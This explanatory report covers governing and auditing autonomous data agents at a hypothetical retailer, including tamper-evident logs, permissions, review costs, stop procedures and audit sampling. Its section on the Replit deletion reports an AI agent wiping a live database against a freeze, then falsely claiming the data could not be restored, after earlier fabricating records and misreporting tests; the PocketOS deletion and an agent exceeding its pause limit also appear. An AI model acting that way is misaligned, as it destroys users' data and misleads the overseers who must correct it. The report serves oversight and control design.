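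The trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe mostly records changes to a system, whereas the decision record covers one action. The retailer needs both, with the record pointing to the relevant entries in the trail. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library that implements part of the design and shows that the software is easy to add. They leave it to future studies to examine how developers and auditors would use such a trail, and they caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not which events caused others.

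### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Rerunning a language model may produce a different output even if the retailer has kept every input, whereas rerunning a database query on the same rows returns the same total.

A model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many providers let customers turn this randomness off, so that the software always picks the most likely token.

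Small differences can remain because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In standard arithmetic on most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many requests together and may add numbers in a different order depending on the number of requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different token. An agent might then split the data by region instead of by source, get different results and reach a different conclusion.

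The provider may also have withdrawn the model or replaced it under the same name. The agent's memory and the documents it searches will have changed too.

The retailer should store the model's exact output, the full text it received, the settings and the responses from every tool. Darinor adds a hash of the configuration, a short code that changes if anyone alters a setting. These records allow two tests.

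In a playback, software feeds the stored model responses and tool results back through the harness and checks that it produces the same pause request. No model runs, so the result should be identical every time. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* describes teams that test agents with replayed interactions for this reason. A playback can expose a bug in the harness or a gap in the record. It can't show what the model would have done with other inputs, because the stored responses were generated from the original ones.

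To test what the pause depended on, the retailer needs live reruns, which are expensive. Testing 40 inputs with 30 runs each takes 1,200 runs, so the retailer would do this only for an important or disputed action. The reruns must also happen while the provider still offers the same model. If the agency complains after the provider withdraws the model, the record can still show what the agent did, but nobody can run the test.

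### Making changes to the record detectable

In the December dispute, the retailer holds the record and benefits if the record favours it, so the agency could reasonably ask for evidence that nobody edited the figures. A hash chain provides some of that evidence.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same code.

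In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the entry before:

```
hash of entry = SHA-256(content of entry + hash of previous entry)
```

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word, which in the library is "GENESIS". Here are three entries with invented hashes, cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
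|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:00, conversion 2.42%, investigation begins | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:03, campaign has 5 orders from 5,000 visits | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 11:04, pause sent | b93a | 04fd |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "0 orders" to make the campaign look even worse. An auditor's software recalculates the hash of the new text and gets, say, 51d8, which doesn't match the recorded b93a. If the person also replaces b93a with 51d8, entry 2 is consistent again, but entry 3 still contains b93a as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the hash of entry 3, so every later entry has to be changed too. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain. The library's checking function reports how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch is.

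Replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, as Ojewale and colleagues say, but only if the auditor already has a trustworthy copy of the last hash. If someone deletes entry 3, the other two still match, and the record of the pause is gone. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash. The method is public, and a computer can do this for thousands of entries in moments.

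The solution is to store the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the retailer can't change them. The design allows for this by anchoring the trail to an outside timestamping service. If the retailer sends the hash out every hour, it can later rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. Digital signatures also prevent anyone without the signing key from producing a valid new entry, but they don't restrain whoever holds the key.

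Hashes cannot reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent pauses a second campaign through a connection that bypasses the log, the hash chain will still be intact even though the pause is missing. To prevent this, the retailer can give the advertising platform's password only to the pause tool, and require the tool to write its log entry before it can pause a campaign. The retailer can then compare the log with the platform's own change history. A pause that appears only in the platform's history suggests that an entry is missing from the log.

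The chain protects a false entry from alteration just as it protects a true one. If a fault makes the software record 1.42% instead of 2.42% at 11:00, the chain will preserve 1.42%. Wang and colleagues write that protection against alteration "should not be read as evidence of correctness". Entries have to be checked against another source, such as the warehouse's log of the queries it ran, preferably under another team's control. The agent should also have no permission to edit the storage that holds its records.

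### Standards for carrying the record

Three existing standards each cover part of a decision record.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing how things came to exist. It has entities, such as the traffic table, activities, such as a query, and agents, which bear responsibility. The marketing manager and the AI system would both be agents, and PROV can record that one acted on behalf of the other. It is stable and broad enough for most of the provenance graph. Wang and colleagues take several of their relations from it, but it has no equivalent of Support or Contradict.

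OpenLineage covers data pipelines. When a job runs, it emits an event that names the job, the run, and the input and output datasets. Common pipeline tools such as Airflow and Spark can produce these events. For the retailer, these events would show which load last filled the traffic table before 11:00, but not what the agent did next.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for traces, and its conventions for AI give common names to the parts of an agent's run. For example, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for one call to a model and names it after the operation and the model. These conventions are not yet settled. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and the new repository had no official release.

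Changes to field names can make records hard to find later. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to change the default version, so both names remain in use. An auditor who searches only for the new name will miss records that use the old one and may conclude that they don't exist. The retailer should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace.

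It also needs its own fields for the business rule, the metric's definition and its version. A workable arrangement is to use each standard for what it covers and put the same record number on everything. The retailer should check that its tracing tool stores the text of prompts and results, because a trace with only names and times doesn't show what input the model received.

### Gaps in current systems

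Wang and colleagues find three gaps in the 71 works they reviewed. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and repairing damage. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action and its repair. They also find no reported protection against later changes to traces in the systems they describe.

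The review collected works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and no second person independently checked its judgements. Much of the work on monitoring agents has not been peer reviewed, and a commercial product may do better than the research systems. But the pattern is plausible, since developers mostly use traces to fix their own software and have little reason to protect a trace from themselves.

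A company also can't yet buy a system based on a completeness score, the share of events that a trace contains. Calculating that share requires a full list of events, including those the trace missed. Wang and colleagues point out that checking whether the record is consistent over time needs no outside information. For example, the retailer could count how often its agent used a note after someone had invalidated it.

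*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares types of decision system by how fully a company can document them. Systems that use fixed rules allow a complete record, while those that combine rules with machine learning allow only a partial one. With agents, decisions spread over many steps, evidence ends up in several places and responsibility becomes unclear. The comparison is theoretical, but it fits the retailer's case, where the platform holds the receipt, the warehouse holds the queries and the model provider may hold the only copy of the model's answers.

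### Cost, retention and personal data

Storage for the text is cheap. If the agent carries out 100 investigations a day, each with ten model calls of 100 kilobytes, the retailer stores 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. Snapshots can be larger, but the retailer needs to keep only the rows that a query read. The traffic table has one row per hour, source and type of device. With ten sources and three types of device, the figures for 3 November up to 11 a.m. fill 330 rows.

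Those rows are totals, however. An auditor can use them to confirm that 605 divided by 25,000 is 2.42%, but not that the 605 leaves out test orders. Checking for test orders requires the individual orders, which are far more numerous and contain names and addresses. The retailer could store order numbers and statuses without the customers' details, which is enough to recount the orders.

The record also has to be kept until any dispute about the action is over. The retailer's warehouse deletes hourly traffic after thirty days, and the model provider may keep its data no longer than that. Darinor gives 30 days as the published default retention period for OpenAI's programming interface, and none for customers whose terms forbid retention. A company should check its own contract and keep its own copy of the record. The law sets minimum periods for some systems, but the retailer should also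 consider how long an agency, a customer or an accountant might take to raise a question.

Keeping everything for years also creates risks. Wang and colleagues note that traces may contain customer data, confidential documents and passwords. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible, removing sensitive passages, and recording who reads the logs. They also warn against using such records to monitor staff. For example, the retailer's log would show how many seconds the marketing manager spends on each approval. Those times are useful evidence of how well she reviews actions, but they also record her working day in detail.

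Deleting a customer's message from an entry breaks the hash chain, because the entry's hash no longer matches. The retailer can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only its hash in the chain. After it deletes the message, the hashes in the chain still match, but nobody can read the message. The same arrangement lets the retailer show the agency one entry in full and only the hashes of the others.

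A plain hash can reveal short pieces of information. For example, a computer can hash all of the roughly one billion possible British mobile numbers and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete the two together.

Copies of deleted data may survive in the agent's memory. If the agent read a customer's complaint in October and stored the note "Mrs Hughes in Leeds received a faulty coat", deleting the complaint leaves the note in place, and the agent can still retrieve it. According to Ding and colleagues, one property that such systems should preserve is that deleting an item also deletes everything derived from it. The retailer can do this only if it recorded a Derive relation from the complaint to the note when the agent wrote the note.

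## Deciding which actions an agent may take without review

The decision record shows whether the October rule allowed the pause on 3 November, but not whether the manager should have approved that rule. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do, and whether anyone can undo them. Microsoft's operations agents, part of its Fabric data platform, are a useful case because Microsoft documents how a customer grants permission and the limits of some of the controls.

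### How an operations agent gets permission to act

A customer writes business goals and instructions in English, chooses a data source and lists the actions the agent may take. An action can start a notebook (a saved program) or a workflow in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for connecting applications. When the customer saves these settings, a language model turns them into the playbook of data, rules and actions. Once someone presses Start, the agent runs its queries every five minutes, according to Microsoft's *Operations agent best practices and limitations*.

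When the data meet a rule's condition, the agent sends a Microsoft Teams message with context and a recommended action. Microsoft's *Operations agent actions* explains that the recipient selects Yes or No and can first change values such as an amount. The recipient can also make the rule "autonomous," which lets the agent act without asking again.

The manager decides whether to let a rule act without review while looking at one recommendation about one campaign, but the rule will apply to every future case that matches. She may be right that this campaign is failing and still not know how the query handles the others.

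The message may not help her much either. Crossjoin's *Using Fabric Operations Agents And Workspace Monitoring With Power BI*, a practitioner's account, describes an agent set up to report dashboard errors, along with the user's name, the error message and several identifiers. The writer had to rewrite the instructions several times before the model produced a working query, and says the attempt would have failed without testing the queries by hand. The final query returned every requested detail, but the Teams message left them out. This was a single test of an alert with no action attached, but a manager who received such a message would have to choose Yes or No without the figures. Microsoft says the system may also switch to simplified messages under heavy use, so she could get less context when she has many requests to approve.

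An operations agent doesn't support rules that join two conditions with AND, such as the October rule, which requires that the campaign is lowering conversion and costs less than £5,000 a day. The retailer could put the cost check in the workflow that pauses the campaign. That is a better place for it, because the workflow then applies the limit to every pause, whatever triggered it.

Recommendations also expire after three days. If the agent recommends a pause at 11 a.m. on Friday, the manager can still approve it at 9 a.m. on Monday using Friday's figures. The workflow should therefore check the conversion rate again before it pauses the campaign. If nobody answers, a campaign with a budget of £4,500 a day can spend £13,500 before the recommendation expires.

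Microsoft announced in June 2026 that operations agents were generally available, although its setup guide, *Create and configure operations agents*, still carried a preview label that month. In November several newer features, including an agent for monitoring data pipelines, were in preview, according to *Microsoft Fabric Copilot and Agents*, a guide from the data consultancy Kanerika. Kanerika also says that operations agents act only after a person approves, which contradicts Microsoft's description of autonomous rules. At the launch in November 2025, Techzine reported that organisations would decide what runs automatically. Kanerika is probably describing the default, but customers should check what their installation allows before relying on an approval step.

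### Whose permissions the agent uses

An operations agent queries data and carries out actions with the credentials of the person who created it. Suppose that person is an engineer at the retailer who can edit every campaign, price and stock order. A marketing assistant receives the agent's messages and approves a price cut. She couldn't have changed the price herself, but the action runs with the engineer's permissions. Recipients need write access to the agent, which limits who can approve actions, but someone can have that access without being allowed to set prices.

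The agent's queries also return any data the engineer is allowed to see, so a message could show the assistant figures that row-level security would otherwise hide from her. The pricing system may record the engineer as the person who cut the price. By default the engineer also receives the recommendations, so one person can write the agent's instructions, supply its permissions and approve its results.

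The arrangement also ties the agent to one employee's account. A customer on Microsoft's *real-time intelligence* forum writes that each operations agent now gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, but still acts with its creator's permissions. The customer worries that an agent could lose access when its creator changes jobs, and asks for a way to transfer ownership and an alert when an agent loses a permission.

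In its guidance for other products, Microsoft instead describes giving an agent its own identity as ideal for autonomous work such as scheduled tasks and monitoring. The benefits it lists include distinguishing the agent's operations from people's, giving the agent only the access it needs, and keeping it out of critical security roles. Microsoft's SRE Agent, which helps to run cloud software, uses its own identity first. If that identity lacks a permission, the agent can temporarily use a person's, but only users with an administrator role can authorise this.

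Using a person's permissions makes more sense when that person has just asked for something. Fabric's data agents answer questions with read-only queries that run with the permissions of whoever asked. An agent that runs automatically every five minutes has no such user. Microsoft has begun to reduce Fabric's reliance on individual accounts through two previews. One lets customers attach a separate identity to some data stores and streams, and the other lets them call data agents from a non-human account. Neither preview covers operations agents.

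The retailer should give its agent an account that can pause campaigns but can't delete them or raise their budgets, and the credentials should be short-lived. When the model requests a pause, the pause tool checks the rule and then gets a token from a credential service. The token is a code that authorises one operation on one campaign and expires after ten minutes. The tool never passes the token to the model. If the token ends up in a log, whoever finds it the next day can't use it. Some advertising platforms may not offer permissions this narrow, in which case the tool has to hold a password with broader permissions and enforce the limits itself.

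### An authorised action can rest on a wrong figure

A permission system checks which account is acting, on what, and within which limit, but not the reason for the action. Suppose an agent may reorder stock for up to £20,000. The retailer sold 100 coats last week, but every order went out in two parcels, and a bad join between the order and parcel records counts each coat twice. The agent orders 200 replacements at £70 each, spending £14,000 instead of £7,000. Every permission check passes because the account is authorised, the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit.

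An agent can also exceed its authority and get a good result. It might correctly find that a campaign costing £8,000 a day brings in no orders, and pause it although the rule only covers campaigns costing up to £5,000. The retailer saves money, but it should still treat the pause as a fault and find out how the agent got past the limit, because the next unauthorised pause may rest on a wrong figure.

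Spending limits contain the damage in both cases, because they work even when nobody knows whether the figure was right. But a limit on each action isn't enough. If the retailer runs 40 campaigns at £4,000 a day, the October rule would let the agent stop £160,000 of daily advertising, one permitted pause at a time. The retailer could add a limit of three pauses a day, covering campaigns with a combined budget of no more than £10,000. The pause tool has to count each pause and reserve its share of the budget limit before acting. Otherwise, two investigations running at the same time may each pause a campaign when the limit allows only one more.

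How often the agent acts matters too. Microsoft warns that highly responsive agents can overuse automated actions and make a system unstable. If a rule cuts the price by 5% at every five-minute check, the price falls to 54% of its starting level within an hour. A rule that sets the discount to 5% can run twelve times without changing the price again after the first. The retailer should also require a waiting period between price changes, such as a day, so that customers have time to respond and the agent can measure whether the last change worked.

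### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

```
p x d x L > c

p = chance that the action is a mistake
d = share of mistakes that the reviewer catches
L = loss from a mistake that goes through
c = cost of one review
```

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are mistakes, review catches 70% of them, each uncaught mistake loses the retailer £5,000, and each review costs £40. Review then prevents an average loss of £70 per action, so it is worth the cost. If the retailer can reverse mistakes quickly enough to cut the loss to £500, review prevents an average loss of only £7 and is no longer worth it. Making an action easier to undo can therefore do more good than adding an approver.

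Passing the test doesn't make an action safe, and a very poor review can pass it. Suppose a manager who costs £100 an hour spends 18 seconds on each approval and catches 5% of the mistakes. Her click costs 50p and prevents £5 of losses, ten times its cost, but 95% of the mistakes still go through. It is more useful to compare the total cost of each arrangement, with L at £5,000:

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Expected loss that remains | Total per action |
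|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| An 18-second click | £0.50 | £95 | £95.50 |
| A proper check | £40 | £30 | £70 |

The formula also leaves out the cost of waiting. By 11 a.m. on 3 November, the failing campaign had spent £2,000 since midnight, or about £180 an hour. If approval takes an hour and 98% of the recommended pauses are right, waiting costs nearly £180 per recommendation, which is more than the £70 a proper check saves. In that case the agent should pause the campaign at once, but only because the manager can reverse the pause. She should check it within the hour and resume the campaign if the agent was wrong.

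A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p. Microsoft's evaluation of operations agents concludes that they consistently generate valid queries and select appropriate actions, but it gives no error rate, and even a published rate would describe other companies' data. The retailer can instead calculate the value of p above which review saves money, which is c / (d × L). With a loss of £5,000 the threshold is 1.1%, and with a loss of £500 it is 11.4%. An analyst may be able to say that the agent is wrong less than one time in ten, which is enough to show that review would not save money at £500, without knowing whether the true rate is 1% or 3%, which determines whether it would at £5,000.

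Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 3% one takes many cases. If an analyst checks 150 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. A run of 20 good recommendations is consistent with an error rate as high as 14%, though it might well persuade a manager to make a rule autonomous.

The test fails most seriously when mistakes share a cause. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a month, each with a 2% chance of being a £5,000 mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the retailer can expect about 20 a month, costing £100,000. If instead every action relies on one definition that has a 2% chance of being wrong, most months will have no mistakes, but in a bad month all 1,000 actions will be mistakes and the retailer will lose £5 million. The average monthly loss is £100,000 in both cases, so the formula gives the same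 result.

Reviewing each action may not help here, because the manager reads figures that all come from the same wrong definition. Each looks consistent with the last, so she may approve all 1,000. It makes more sense to apply the test to the rule before it goes live. With p at 2%, d at 70% and L at £5 million, a thorough check of the rule and its definitions prevents an average loss of £70,000, which would justify several days of an analyst's time. The retailer should also limit how many actions the agent can take before someone compares the results with an outside source. If the limit is 20, the loss from one wrong definition is at most £100,000.

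Some losses don't belong in this calculation. A company that can't survive a £5 million loss shouldn't risk one because the average loss looks affordable, and an email that reveals one customer's purchases to another harms someone who never agreed to the risk.

### Which actions the retailer can undo

Microsoft advises customers to consider use cases carefully in high-stakes industries, such as healthcare, medicine, finance and law, where an agent's actions are irreversible or highly consequential. Industry is a rough guide, since a single retailer can take both minor, reversible actions and irreversible or highly consequential ones.

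| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards | A sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a campaign | Resume it | Orders missed during the pause | Autonomous, with daily limits |
| Offer a 10% discount | End it | Orders already placed at the lower price | Autonomous, with a cap on the total given away |
| Reorder stock | Cancel before the supplier ships | Perhaps a cancellation fee | A veto period that ends before shipping |
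| Email 40,000 customers | Nobody can | Everything | Individual approval |
| Delete old customer records | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup | Individual approval, or a delayed deletion |

The retailer can sometimes redesign an action to move it up this table. If the delete tool only marks records as deleted, and ordinary software erases them 30 days later, the retailer can easily undo a mistake during those 30 days. An email tool could send to 200 customers first, then wait an hour for complaints before sending to the rest.

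An agent can make changes to stored data on a branch, which is a separate version of the tables. The branch at first points to the same stored files as the main version, so creating it takes little time or space. When the agent changes something, the software writes new files that belong only to the branch. The website, the dashboards and other agents keep reading the main version. Software then runs checks on the branch. If they all pass, it merges the branch, and all the changes appear in the main version together. If any check fails, it deletes the branch.

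Suppose the agent finds 1,200 duplicate orders among 500,000 and tries to remove them. The retailer's checks might require that each order number appears once, that total revenue is within 0.5% of the payment provider's figure, that the agent has removed no more than 1% of the rows, and that no other table has changed. On its first attempt, the agent wrongly treats any two orders from the same customer on the same day as duplicates and removes 9,000 rows, or 1.8% of the table. The merge therefore fails, and no customer loses an order.

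Tagliabue and Greco (2025), of the data company Bauplan, proposed this approach for AI agents in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. In their prototype, agents repair broken data pipelines, and a repair reaches the live data only if the result passes checks. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the program's author.

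With branches, safety depends mostly on the checks. The agent must not be able to edit them or merge its work without passing them, and they catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. An agent that removed 1,200 genuine small orders might pass all four of the retailer's checks. New orders will also arrive while the agent works, so the software has to combine them with the branch and repeat the checks before merging. Branches also protect only data. If another agent orders stock based on a bad merge, restoring the table won't cancel the order.

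### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The agent belonged to Replit, whose software writes and runs applications from plain-language instructions. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, who was building an application with the agent and posting publicly about the experience. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

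By Lemkin's account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to act without permission. On the ninth day, it ran a command that wiped the database. When he questioned it, the agent acknowledged that it had broken his instructions and said it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. It also told him that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. Earlier in the project, he said, the agent had created records of people who didn't exist and misreported test results.

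Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

Replit's product is a coding agent, and Lemkin was experimenting, but an analytics agent with write access could fail in the same way. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and enforcing it would have required removing the agent's access to the live database. The word "panicked" explains little because it comes from the model's own description of its behavior, generated after the event.

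The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand, or overwritten the version he could still restore. After an incident, the retailer should check the database platform for available versions rather than rely on what the agent reports. It should also practise a restore before it gives any agent write access, because an untested backup is a poor reason to lower L in the review test.

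### Stopping an agent

A customer can shut down an operations agent at any time. This stops the agent from monitoring new data and from recommending or taking new actions. But workflows it has already started in other systems may not stop immediately, because they run independently. Microsoft leaves the customer to manage those workflows in the systems where they run.

Suppose the agent starts a workflow that cuts the prices of 2,000 products, one every second. After five minutes, a manager sees the mistake and presses Stop. The workflow has already changed 300 prices, and it changes the other 1,700 over the next 28 minutes, even though the agent's screen shows that the agent has stopped.

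The retailer needs a stop procedure that reaches those systems:

1. Block new actions at the tools, and revoke the agent's credentials.
2. Use the decision records to find every workflow that the agent has started and that hasn't finished, and cancel each one.
3. Ask each outside system whether anything is still changing, instead of relying on the agent's status.
4. Decide whether to complete or reverse whatever is half done.

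Revoking an agent's credentials is harder when they belong to a person. Locking the engineer's account would stop the agent's queries, but it would also lock her out, perhaps just when the retailer needs her to correct the prices. The price workflow might also keep running if it connects to the shop with its own password. A more reliable method is to have the workflow check a shared stop signal before changing each product's price, so that at most one more price changes after the manager sets the signal.

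Some workflows shouldn't be stopped at an arbitrary point. If a workflow refunds a customer and then cancels her parcel, stopping it between those steps leaves her with both the refund and the goods. Whoever builds the workflow should mark the points where it can safely stop. Anyone on duty should be allowed to stop the agent, since a needless stop usually does little harm, but only the rule's owner should restart it. The retailer should rehearse the whole procedure on a harmless workflow, because the list of connected systems is likely to be incomplete the first time.

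### Widening an agent's authority in stages

The manager can extend the agent's authority in stages. She could begin with the pause tool disconnected, so that the agent only records what it would have done. Next, it would recommend pauses and she would approve each one. It would then pause campaigns of up to £500 a day by itself, and later those up to the £5,000 limit. Discounts would go through the same stages separately, since good judgement about advertising is weak evidence of good judgement about prices.

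Commercial products support this only in part. According to Microsoft, Fabric administrators can enable operations agents for particular groups of staff, but this setting does not limit how much an agent may spend. On the same forum as the identity request, a customer asks for a dry run in Activator, another Fabric tool, which triggers actions from rules. The dry run would replay past events through a rule and show which actions the rule would have triggered, without taking them. In the customer's example, a team that wants to lower a temperature threshold from 90 to 85 degrees first replays a week of readings to count the extra alerts.

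If the agent recommends three pauses a week, collecting 150 live cases takes nearly a year. An analyst could assemble them sooner by replaying past days, though she would have to work out whether each pause was right. She couldn't rely on the manager's approvals for this, because the manager may have been wrong. The cases should also include unusual days, because results from 150 ordinary mornings are a poor guide to how the agent will perform on the last Friday in November, when traffic and discounts are both far from normal.

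It should be easier to reduce the agent's authority than to expand it. Besides suspending rules when a definition changes, software can again require individual approval for actions under a rule when a data source starts arriving late or when the agent has reached its daily limit three days in a row. It should also do so when the provider replaces the model, because the 150 cases were evidence about the old model.

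## Auditing an agent that runs all the time

The retailer's manager gave the agent its authority because of how it had handled past cases. The agent has acted every day since then, though the head of finance may have changed a definition or an engineer may have changed a data feed. An audit checks whether the agent should keep that authority by examining its past actions against stated criteria. The auditor must be someone who did not produce those actions. Companies also run three other checks on the agent that people often mistake for audits.

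| Check | When it happens | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Before a change goes live | An analyst runs 50 standard questions through a new version of the prompt |
| Live monitoring | All the time | Software warns the manager that the agent has reached its daily limit |
| Incident investigation | After a complaint or a loss | Someone works out what happened on 3 November because the advertising agency objects |
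| Audit | At planned intervals | Someone from outside the team checks 300 decisions, most of which nobody has complained about |

Investigations can't show how often the agent is wrong, because each one starts from a case someone noticed. If the agent wrongly pauses 40 campaigns in a year and the agencies dispute two of them, the retailer will investigate only those two and miss the other 38.

### What an audit needs

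Ojewale and colleagues write that accountability requires people who can be identified and questioned, the possibility of consequences, and records that support all this. For the retailer's agent, this means auditors need criteria, access, independence and the power to get faults corrected.

The auditor has to fix the criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise she may excuse the November pause because sales later recovered, or condemn it because a few of the campaign's visitors came back on Friday. The criteria for a pause might be:

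```
figure:      the auditor's own query gives the same rate, within 0.05 points
diagnosis:   counting orders within seven days of a click, the campaign
             cost more than £20 per order
permission:  the rule in force that day allowed this pause
record:      an outsider can repeat these checks from the stored record
```

The diagnosis line uses information that the agent didn't have on the day. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people labelled mistakes in 2,518 agent runs, judging each step on the evidence available at that point. The auditor should record both whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence the agent had and whether it turned out well, since the quality of a decision doesn't always match its outcome.

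She also needs direct access to the decision records, the warehouse and the advertising platform's own history, because asking the agent what it did would only let her audit its summary.

Independence matters for appearances, but also because an independent auditor can catch mistakes that the original analyst would repeat. An analyst who forgot to exclude automated visits from the conversion rate will probably forget again when she checks it.

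Finally, each finding needs an owner who can act on it and a deadline, after which software suspends the rule. A data engineer can't do much about a finding on the October rule if only the marketing manager may change that rule. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, calls for each AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results.

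### Test questions with known answers

The cheapest regular check is a set of questions whose answers the company already knows. OpenAI tests its internal data agent this way. According to Xu and colleagues, the team picks questions about metrics that it most needs to get right and writes a reference query for each by hand. Software then goes through these steps:

1. It sends the question, in plain language, to the part of the agent that writes queries.
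2. It runs the agent's query and the reference query.
3. It compares the two queries and the two sets of results.
4. It passes the comparison to a grading model, which returns a score and a reason.

The software converts both queries into a form that shows only their structure, because the same date filter can be written in several ways and matching the text would fail many correct answers. The grader also allows harmless differences, such as an extra column. The tests run continuously, so the team notices when a change to the agent breaks an answer that used to be right. The agent's reasoning helps explain failures. In one case Xu describes, the agent used a curated table instead of a raw one because it mistook the question for a dashboard request.

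The retailer could run 50 such questions every night, but they would cover only what somebody thought to ask. OpenAI's test questions come from the most common and most important ones, but an agent investigating a fall in conversion may write a query that nobody has written before. The tests also check only the figure. On 3 November the agent could have passed all 50 and still blamed the wrong campaign, or blamed the right one and paused it in breach of a contract. Memories are also a gap, because when Xu spoke, tests of how the agent uses them were still only an idea.

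The reference queries may be wrong too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SQL experts checked two public benchmarks and found wrong queries, misunderstood data or ambiguous questions in 52.8% of examples from a subset of BIRD and 62.8% from Spider 2.0-Snow. One reference query had swapped latitude and longitude. Correcting a sample of 100 BIRD questions raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first out of 16. The retailer should have a second person write each reference query independently, and treat a failed test as a possible mistake in either query.

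### How many actions to check

To learn how often the agent is wrong in its ordinary work, the auditor has to draw from that work at random. If the agent errs at a rate p, and errors are independent, the chance that n randomly drawn actions contain no error is:

```
(1 - p)^n
```

If the error rate p is 1% and the auditor checks n = 299 actions, the chance of finding no errors is just under 5%. At higher error rates the chance is even smaller, so an auditor who checks about 300 actions and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

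| Claim, at 95% confidence | Checks needed if she finds no error | If she finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

She has to choose the column in advance. Suppose she plans for 299 checks but extends to 473 if she finds one error. An agent that is wrong exactly 1% of the time would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

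The sample should include decisions to do nothing. An auditor who looks only at pauses will miss the failing campaigns that the agent left running. She could draw six decisions a week from an agent that runs all year, which gives about 300. If the provider replaces the model in June, she has only about 150 for each model, enough to support a claim of 2%.

#### Rare and costly errors

Suppose in one year the agent changes 9,900 discounts, each of which could lose the retailer up to £50, and places 100 stock orders, each of which could lose up to £20,000. A random sample of 300 of these 10,000 actions will contain about three of the stock orders. If one order was a £20,000 mistake, the auditor has a 97% chance of missing it.

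She should weight the sample by possible loss instead. The stock orders account for £2 million of the £2.495 million at risk, so she checks all 100 and spends the other 200 checks on randomly drawn discounts. She then has to undo the weighting when she estimates the error rate. If she finds three wrong orders and one wrong discount, the error rate in her sample is 4 in 300, or 1.3%. But each discount she checked represents 49.5 discounts, so the estimate for the year is about 52 errors in 10,000 actions, or 0.5%. The wrong orders may have lost £60,000 and the wrong discounts about £2,500.

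Some dangerous actions have no monetary amount attached. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026) cites the PocketOS incident of April 2026, in which an AI agent deleted an organisation's entire production database. An auditor should check every irreversible action, which is easy if the agent has three narrow tools and hard if it can run any command. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and a keyword search missed 77% of them.

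#### Errors with one cause

Suppose the auditor draws ten decisions from each of 30 days and finds no errors. If a bad data load would spoil every decision made that day, her 300 checks amount to only 30 independent observations, and the error rate could be as high as 9.5%. Checking one decision from each of 300 days would give much better evidence for the same work. A wrong definition can last all year, though, so she should also check each version of each definition once, thoroughly.

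Errors also cluster within a single investigation. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The auditor should therefore sample whole investigations and count each as one case, even if it contains 20 queries.

### Planting faults

Real errors may be too rare for the auditor to test whether anyone would catch them, so the auditor can plant errors in a copy of the data warehouse, with the agent's tools disconnected from the real systems.

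| Planted fault | What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A stale definition: version 2 of the conversion rate goes back into the prompt while the compiler uses version 3 | Two definitions of one metric | Report the conflict and take no action |
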